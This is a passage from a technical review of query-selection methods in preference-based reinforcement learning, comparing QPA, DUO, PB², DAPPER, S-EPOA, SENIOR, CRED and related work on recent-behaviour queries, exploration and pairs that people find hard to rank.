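Hu and colleagues then tested QPA with 20% or 50% of its queries drawn from the whole replay buffer and the rest from the recent store. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell, which they present as evidence that exploring through queries wastes answers.

Random draws from the whole buffer mostly return behaviour that earlier, worse policies produced, so the test shows only that random old clips are less useful for training than recent ones. A rule that selected the few old clips that might show a better way to move could do better, but it would need a way to recognise them. Hu and colleagues themselves point out that random draws include high-reward behaviour only by chance.

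The experiment also doesn't separately test pairs that compare a recent clip with an old one. These pairs include the current behaviour, and the reward model can learn from the answers whether the latest change was an improvement. A third of the queries in REC, a drone method, are pairs of this kind.

Hu and colleagues tried stores of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. A store of 50 brought no improvement on Quadruped running, but a store of 5 was not always better than one of 10. Hu and colleagues suggest that pairs from a very small store are too similar to be informative.

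### DUO: recent, uncertain and varied queries

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the preference for current behaviour but adds uncertainty and diversity. It applies three steps in sequence.

One method scores each stored trajectory with the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is high when the current policy would probably take the same actions. It discards trajectories that score below average and samples the rest in proportion to how far they exceed the average. If four trajectories score −900, −700, −500 and −300, the average is −600, so the method discards the first two and samples the others 25% and 75% of the time. QPA's store holds only recent trajectories, but this method can also pick an old one that still resembles what the current policy does.

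The method then cuts segments from those trajectories and pairs them at random. It drops every pair for which all three reward models predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability that the first segment wins. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a gap of 0.8, while 0.55, 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.1. The method drops a pair with probabilities of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.6, despite its gap of 0.39, because all three are above 0.5.

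Finally, it represents each remaining pair by the step-by-step difference in predicted reward between its segments, clusters similar pairs, and asks about the pair nearest each cluster's centre. Feng and colleagues argue that using distance between raw states would instead select many different kinds of bad behaviour. That could be one reason B-Pref's coverage rule, which measured distance between states, did no better than uniform sampling. The number of clusters depends on the data, so a session can ask fewer queries than planned and save the rest for later.

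Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and QPA on seven tasks, with five runs each. DUO performed best on five tasks, slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah, and about as well as the others on Door Open, where it needed about 2,760 queries and the others used nearly their whole budget. When the teacher gave wrong answers 10% of the time, QPA did slightly better than DUO on Quadruped, possibly because DUO's clustering removes the repeated queries that would average out mistakes.

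Some of DUO's gain comes from its smaller sessions, which let it keep asking queries later into training. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' queries over a similar period on Quadruped, all of them improved, though DUO still performed best. This fits the misalignment argument, since a policy that changes after the last query soon produces behaviour that the earlier answers don't cover. It also shows that, with recent-only queries, the feedback schedule matters more than B-Pref's comparison of schedules suggested.

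In an ablation, each of the three steps helped. Feng and colleagues also had one person who was familiar with the task answer 150 queries for each of DUO and PEBBLE, to teach Quadruped to wave a hind leg. The policy trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one person and apparently one training run per method.

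### When the current policy is the wrong place to look

If a policy is stuck in a poor habit, QPA selects only queries about that habit. With the crawling robot, the teacher would compare one crawl with another, the reward model would learn which crawl is better, and no answer would raise the reward for walking. PEBBLE's pre-training produces varied behaviour, but it lasts 9,000 steps, or about nine episodes, in Hu and colleagues' setup. On Walker, feedback sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so the pre-training clips have left the ten-trajectory store by the second session.

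In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) call QPA "overly exploitative" and illustrate this with a two-dimensional navigation task whose goal is in the top right corner. The first four answers led both QPA and their own method to favour the upper left, and QPA was still stuck there after 20 answers.

The method trains three policies. One maximises the learned reward. Each of the other two also gets a bonus for visiting states that reveal which policy is acting, as long as it earns at least 90% of the first policy's reward. The teacher compares clips from different policies. The table gives average returns on the navigation task over five runs, where values closer to zero are better. In the "Ensemble policies" variant, each policy gets its own member of a reward ensemble instead of the bonus.

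| Method | 4 queries | 6 queries | 8 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −141 | −179 | −127 |
| QPA | −406 | −285 | −235 | −112 |
| PEBBLE | −324 | −156 | −196 | −165 |
| RUNE | −360 | −205 | −251 | −147 |
| Ensemble policies | −321 | −168 | −214 | −116 |

QPA did worse than PEBBLE with four, six and eight queries, but best of all the methods with ten. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite with eight queries on a similar task. QPA's standard deviation was about 155 to 165 at the three smaller budgets and 24 at ten queries, as one would expect if some runs get stuck and a few more answers free them. The other methods' results also vary a lot, so the ranking is uncertain. On the DMControl tasks with an error-free teacher, Driss and colleagues found QPA and PB² comparable. Getting stuck may therefore be a problem mainly with very small budgets, or on tasks where the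 early answers point in the wrong direction.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, attribute the problem to training each policy as a continuation of the last, which makes successive behaviours alike. They train a new policy from scratch after every reward update and ask the teacher to compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies. With their settings, each new policy takes about 4.9 million simulated steps and yields ten queries, whereas Hu and colleagues' Walker runs finish all 100 queries in about 200,000 steps. DAPPER therefore suits fast simulators much better than physical robots.

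Like QPA, the method in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) favours queries that are likely under the current policy. But the researchers warn that using only these queries gives "overly localized guidance" and leads the model to overfit early answers. Their method sometimes resets the reward model and its Q-function, depending on the Q-function's outputs. They report better results than existing methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

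Part of the disagreement is about which behaviour the reward model needs to get right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Lindner and colleagues in support of favouring the current policy's behaviour. But their method, IDRL, selects queries whose answers would help distinguish between policies that might be best, and the robot's current policy need not be one of them. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies a similar idea to recorded datasets, where there is no changing policy to follow. It selects pairs of clips according to how much several value functions differ in the gap in value they estimate between the two, so that the answers give information about the best policy. For the crawling robot, a rule like this could select queries about walking, if some clip shows it and some reward model rates it highly. QPA takes much less computation, and it works as long as small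 improvements to the current behaviour lead to good behaviour.

### Combining recent queries with exploration bonuses

Hu and colleagues point out that exploration by the policy and exploration by the queries are separate choices. QPA keeps SAC's built-in randomness, which makes the policy try varied actions, and it performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed that randomness. Asking only about recent behaviour therefore depends on the policy to produce new behaviour to ask about.

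RUNE's bonus could supply that. If the reward models disagree about walking and the bonus leads the crawling robot to take a few steps, those steps enter the recent store, and the next session's queries can include them. The answers then train the reward models on whether walking is better than crawling. Adding the bonus to QPA would mean using several reward models again.

The two aims conflict when answers are scarce. If the bonus leads the robot to take detours in half of its recent trajectories, only a quarter of random pairs compare two clips of ordinary behaviour, and the reward model learns less about the task the robot has already partly learned. Exploration late in training can also lead the policy to behaviour that nobody will evaluate, because the queries have run out. *UBP2* avoids this by ending exploration when the feedback budget runs out.

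In Driss and colleagues' experiments on their navigation task and a maze, with four query budgets each, RUNE scored below plain PEBBLE in six of eight cases. The differences are smaller than the spread between runs, but there is no sign that RUNE's bonus helps with 4 to 20 answers. With so few answers, the reward models' disagreement probably reflects their random starting weights more than the teacher's answers.

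A bonus can also favour states closer to those the teacher has already judged. *SENIOR* estimates a state's density in the preference data and divides it by the state's density in a sample of the replay buffer. A state with densities of 0.2 and 0.02 gets a ratio of 10, while one with 0.2 in both gets 1. The bonus is therefore small for behaviour that has never appeared in a query. *SENIOR* rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and reduces the bonus over time.

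*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to combining the two aims. Its bonus encourages the policy to visit rarely sampled behaviour near what it already does, and its queries mix familiar clips with unfamiliar ones. The paper reports that this method uses answers and experience more efficiently than its baselines on continuous control tasks. A policy that explores only near its current behaviour can still get stuck if every small change lowers its reward, as when a crawling robot has to stand up and fall many times before walking earns more reward than crawling.

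## Pairs that are too alike for a person to compare

The two clips in a query often show nearly the same movement, especially when a rule like QPA's draws both from the last ten episodes. A person who sees no difference has to guess, call a tie or skip the query. Selecting queries by disagreement may make this more common, because reward models tend to disagree about pairs that are nearly equal.

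### Why disagreement favours close pairs

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, turn this idea into a proposition. They assume that each reward model's estimate of a segment's total reward is the true total plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $c$. The noise is independent between models and between the two segments, and $c$ is the same for every segment. Each model then converts its two estimates into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between the totals, the variance of the models' probabilities is approximately

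$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{4}c^2}$$

Since $t$ depends only on the noise, the ranking of pairs depends only on $\Delta$. The product $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest when $\Delta = 0$ and shrinks as $|\Delta|$ grows, so disagreement selection picks the pairs with the most similar true rewards.

| True difference in total reward | Variance if $c = 1$ | Variance if $c = 3$ |
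|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.035 |

With $c = 1$, a tied pair scores more than five times as high as a pair whose totals differ by 4. A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would choose correctly 98% of the time when the totals differ by 4, but could only guess on a tie.

### Where the assumptions fail

Reward models are usually less certain about behaviour that few answers cover. Suppose $c$ is 1 for familiar pairs and 3 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar pair with a true difference of 4 scores 0.102, and a familiar tie scores 0.063. Disagreement selection would query the unfamiliar pair first, although a person could easily answer it. Among equally unfamiliar pairs, it would still favour those with the smallest true difference.

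The noise is also unlikely to be independent between the two clips. If both show the same gait, a model that overrates one probably overrates the other, and the two errors mostly cancel in the difference. With $c = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, a tie's score falls from 0.063 to 0.009, below the score of two unrelated clips that differ by 4. Disagreement selection should therefore avoid many pairs of near-identical clips. The ties it selects may be between behaviours that look different but earn about the same reward, such as a slow walk and a slow hop.

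Finally, the proposition assumes that the models' estimates are centred on the truth. If the models share an error, the rule favours pairs whose predicted totals are close, but their true totals may be far apart. Shared errors are probably common early in training, when the reward models have few answers to learn from.

### How often people can't decide

Two clips can look very different and still be hard to rank. Kadokawa and colleagues showed this with five people who judged videos of a simulated four-legged robot. Each person saw a reference video of the desired posture and two other videos, and chose the one closer to the reference or answered "can't decide". The robots differed in body height and tilt. The researchers calculated each robot's error, meaning how far its posture was from the target, and measured how close a pair was by the difference between the two errors. For example,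 a level robot that stands 16 cm too high and a robot at the right height that tilts by 8 degrees have the same error, so the difference is zero even though the two videos look clearly different.

All five people judged the same 105 pairs. They couldn't decide on about 60% of the closest pairs, but everyone could decide on every pair once the difference exceeded 0.4. A difference of 0.4 is large, roughly that between a perfect posture and one that is both 16 cm too high and tilted by more than 3 degrees. When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on the closest pairs, and always right when the difference exceeded 0.3.

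This suggests that people who can answer "can't decide" mostly lose time on close pairs and make relatively few errors. However, the participants had a reference video on screen and only two features to judge. They might make more errors when deciding something like which of two running styles is better.

Mu and colleagues also found that human answers matched the benchmark's reward less often as the difference in reward shrank. They collected 60 answers at each level of difference on simulated locomotion tasks. The researchers gave the answers themselves and knew the tasks well, so this experiment is weak evidence of how often other people would make mistakes.

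### Ties, guesses and discarded queries

How much harm a close pair does depends on how the teacher responds to it. B-Pref's tie counts support the claim that selecting queries by disagreement or entropy finds close pairs, yet those queries led to better policies. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information. A tie is also an accurate label for a close pair.

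On a tied pair, a teacher who guesses gives the same training signal on average as one who reports a tie, but with more noise. Suppose the reward model predicts a preference probability of 0.9 for such a pair. The gradient depends on the gap between the prediction and the label, which is 0.4 if the teacher reports a tie. If the teacher guesses, the gap is 0.9 half the time and −0.1 the other half, which also averages 0.4. But the guesses that agree with the model make it more confident in its mistake. A neural network trained on only a few hundred answers can also memorise individual guesses, so the noise may not average out. B-Pref's result therefore applies better to people who say they can't tell than to people who guess.

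Mu and colleagues used a simulated teacher to test the effect of guessing. It compares the true returns of the two full episodes the clips came from, and answers at random if they differ by less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the recent average return. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and an average return of 500, it guesses whenever the returns differ by less than 150. The table shows how often the teacher could tell the episodes apart under disagreement selection and under the researchers' own rule. The last two columns assume that half of all guesses are wrong.

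| Task | Clear pairs, disagreement | Clear pairs, S-EPOA | Wrong answers, disagreement | Wrong answers, S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% | 34% | 26% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% | 38% | 27% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% | 37% | 36% |

Under disagreement selection, this teacher gives wrong answers more than three times as often as B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which errs 10% of the time. The comparison doesn't include uniform sampling, so we can't tell whether disagreement selection picks more close pairs than random selection would. The teacher also judges closeness by whole episodes, but the query shows only short clips. If the two episodes earned about the same total reward, its answer is random even when one clip shows a fall and the other a fast run.

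### Selecting clips of different skills

S-EPOA, the method of Mu and colleagues, tries to avoid close pairs by comparing clips of different skills. Before the first query, it trains a policy that takes an extra input $z$, a list of ten numbers. The training reward encourages the policy to behave differently for different values of $z$, so each value comes to stand for a skill, such as a particular way of moving. A separate network, $R(z)$, then learns to predict how much total reward each skill earns under the current reward model. The program scores a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ by

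$$\left(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + \text{Var}(P)\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(P)$ is the usual variance of preference probabilities across the ensemble, and the program rescales both terms to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement and no difference between the skills scores 2. So does a pair with no disagreement and the maximum difference. A pair halfway up on both terms scores 2.25. The rule therefore favours pairs that are both uncertain and different, but it can also select pairs whose answer the reward models already know.

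With guessing teachers, S-EPOA did better than PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME on most of Mu and colleagues' tasks, with five runs each. However, easier questions may not be the main reason, because S-EPOA also pre-trains for 500,000 to a million steps, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. In an ablation on Quadruped running, this pre-training considerably improved results under every selection rule tested. The skill-based rule improved them further, although it hardly changed the share of wrong answers on that task (see the table above). S-EPOA also learned faster when the teacher never guessed. This suggests that much of the gain comes from more varied behaviour, which helps even with a perfect teacher.

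S-EPOA's lead over SURF was also uncertain. With 500 queries and $\epsilon = 0.3$, S-EPOA's return was 444 ± 39 and SURF's was 404 ± 116. With 2,000 queries, the returns were 507 ± 19 and 488 ± 22.

### Selecting clips with clearly different motion

*SENIOR* selects robot-arm clips by how the gripper moves, without using the reward models' uncertainty. It first draws random pairs and estimates how tightly the gripper's positions cluster in each clip. A gripper that stays in one place gives a tight cluster, so *SENIOR* keeps the 30% of pairs with the loosest clusters. It then finds the main direction of motion in each clip and selects the pairs whose two clips differ most in direction.

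The second step may not always work as intended, because the program finds the main direction with principal component analysis, which identifies a line but not which way the gripper moved along it. The method scores a pair of clips by the dot product of their directions and prefers low values. Two clips of the same reaching motion could therefore score either 1 or −1, and −1 counts as the greatest possible difference. Unless the code makes the signs consistent, some of the pairs it ranks as most different may show the same motion.

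On six Meta-World tasks, with 250 to 1,000 queries and five runs per task, adding *SENIOR* raised the average final success rate from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for Meta-Reward-Net. These figures include the effect of the method's exploration bonus, but in an ablation the selection rule and the bonus each helped on their own.

A program answered all the queries from the true reward, so these experiments don't test whether the selected pairs are easier for people to compare. The gain must come from something else, perhaps because clips with a lot of motion are more likely to show the arm reaching for or moving the object, which teaches the reward model more about the task. In another experiment on two of the tasks, the selection rule did much worse when 10% of the answers were wrong. The experimenters added those errors regardless of which clips were being compared, so this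 test couldn't show whether clearer motion prevents mistakes.

### Creating clearer comparisons

If every stored clip shows a similar gait, no selection rule can find an easy comparison. In DAPPER, Kadokawa and colleagues therefore train policies to be easy to tell apart. Each "can't decide" answer helps train a network that predicts whether a person could rank two policies. A new policy's reward is 40% the learned preference reward and 60% this network's average prediction across comparisons with earlier policies.

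In the DAPPER experiments, a simulated teacher refused to rank pairs whose difference was below a threshold. At the highest threshold, 0.4, DAPPER needed the fewest queries to reach the target posture. Without the reward for being easy to tell apart, it needed more than three times as many, and the methods that compare clips from a single policy failed to reach the target within 2,000 queries. DAPPER also uses the network to choose which earlier policy to show, but this makes almost no difference with the listed settings. The sampling weight is $\exp(0.001\,D)$, where $D$ is a probability, so no policy can be more than about 0.1% more likely to be chosen than another. The benefit therefore comes from how the policies are trained.

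*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates each comparison from scratch. Its reward model is a weighted sum of a few features, such as path length and the distance a delivery robot travels on each kind of terrain. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights, draws several different sets of weights from it, and computes the best route for each set. It then shows the person the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It also changes the environment, for example by turning a stretch of grass into gravel, to find a setting in which the person's answer would be more informative.

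This approach tends to produce clear choices because each route is the best one under some plausible set of preferences. If one set favours short routes and another favours avoiding asphalt, the person chooses between a short route over asphalt and a longer one around it. Likewise, if two models in a reward ensemble confidently predict opposite answers and one of them is right, the pair should be easy for a person to judge.

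In one study, 25 participants each answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The table gives median results. Ease of comparison is on a scale from 1 to 7, and workload is the score on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical effort. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the reward that the instructions defined.

| Method | Ease of comparison | Workload | Accuracy, tabletop task | Accuracy, navigation task |
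|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 6.0 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 4.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Policy trained on the average belief | 5.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Tung and colleagues report that all of CRED's advantages were significant except its higher accuracy than random trajectories on the tabletop task. The navigation result differs from the earlier simulations, where random trajectories in random environments were at least as accurate as CRED. These trajectories don't have to reach the goal, which makes them more varied, but people found them hard to interpret. Part of the reversal could also come from the small number of queries, since each person answered only six.

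CRED would be hard to use with the other systems in this field because it relies on a handful of meaningful features and on a simulator whose terrain or objects the program can change. With a neural reward ensemble, it would also need a trained policy for each candidate reward, as posterior sampling does.

### Telling the person what to look for

A pair can also be hard to compare because the person doesn't know which aspect of it matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a sentence to each query that names a feature and asks the person to focus on it. A robot arm first learns from demonstrations. The program then identifies features that the demonstrations didn't handle consistently, such as the distance between a cup of coffee and a person, and asks the person for comparisons about those features.

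Twelve people tried four versions, with the explanation, the targeted queries, both or neither. They answered ten queries for each of two tasks. Each addition significantly improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together than separately. The explanation, which directed the person's attention, also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. Targeting the queries had no significant effect on workload ($p = 0.985$).

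This approach has drawbacks. If people judge only one feature, their answers don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally. In simulation with a single neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. The user study also gave the program the correct list of neglected features, which a real system would have to infer. A neural reward model that works on raw joint angles has no such list, so the program would first need a way to describe in words what the ensemble disagrees about.

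### What simulated teachers leave out

Simulated teachers can make errors, but the experimenter must decide in advance when those errors happen. People's errors depend on what they are looking for and, as Li and colleagues argue, on what the clips look like. An experiment with a simulated teacher can therefore show how much a given error rate harms the policy, but not which selection rule would lead people to make the most errors.

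The studies with people don't fully answer this either. Mu and colleagues compared their rule, S-EPOA, with three existing methods. They labelled 20 queries per run over three runs and found S-EPOA's pairs easier to distinguish. They didn't include uniform sampling, and the researchers were again the labellers. Neither CRED nor the work on explanations uses a deep reward ensemble.

Experiments in which a program answers the queries leave out effort, because the program answers a close pair as quickly as an obvious one. These experiments count queries, but people care about how long the answers take. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants needed about seven, though they also had a reference video to watch. If people take seven seconds on pairs selected by disagreement and four on random pairs, they could answer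 2,450 random queries in the time they take to answer 1,400 selected by disagreement. Each answer to a query selected by disagreement would then need to be 75% more useful than an answer to a random one to break even.
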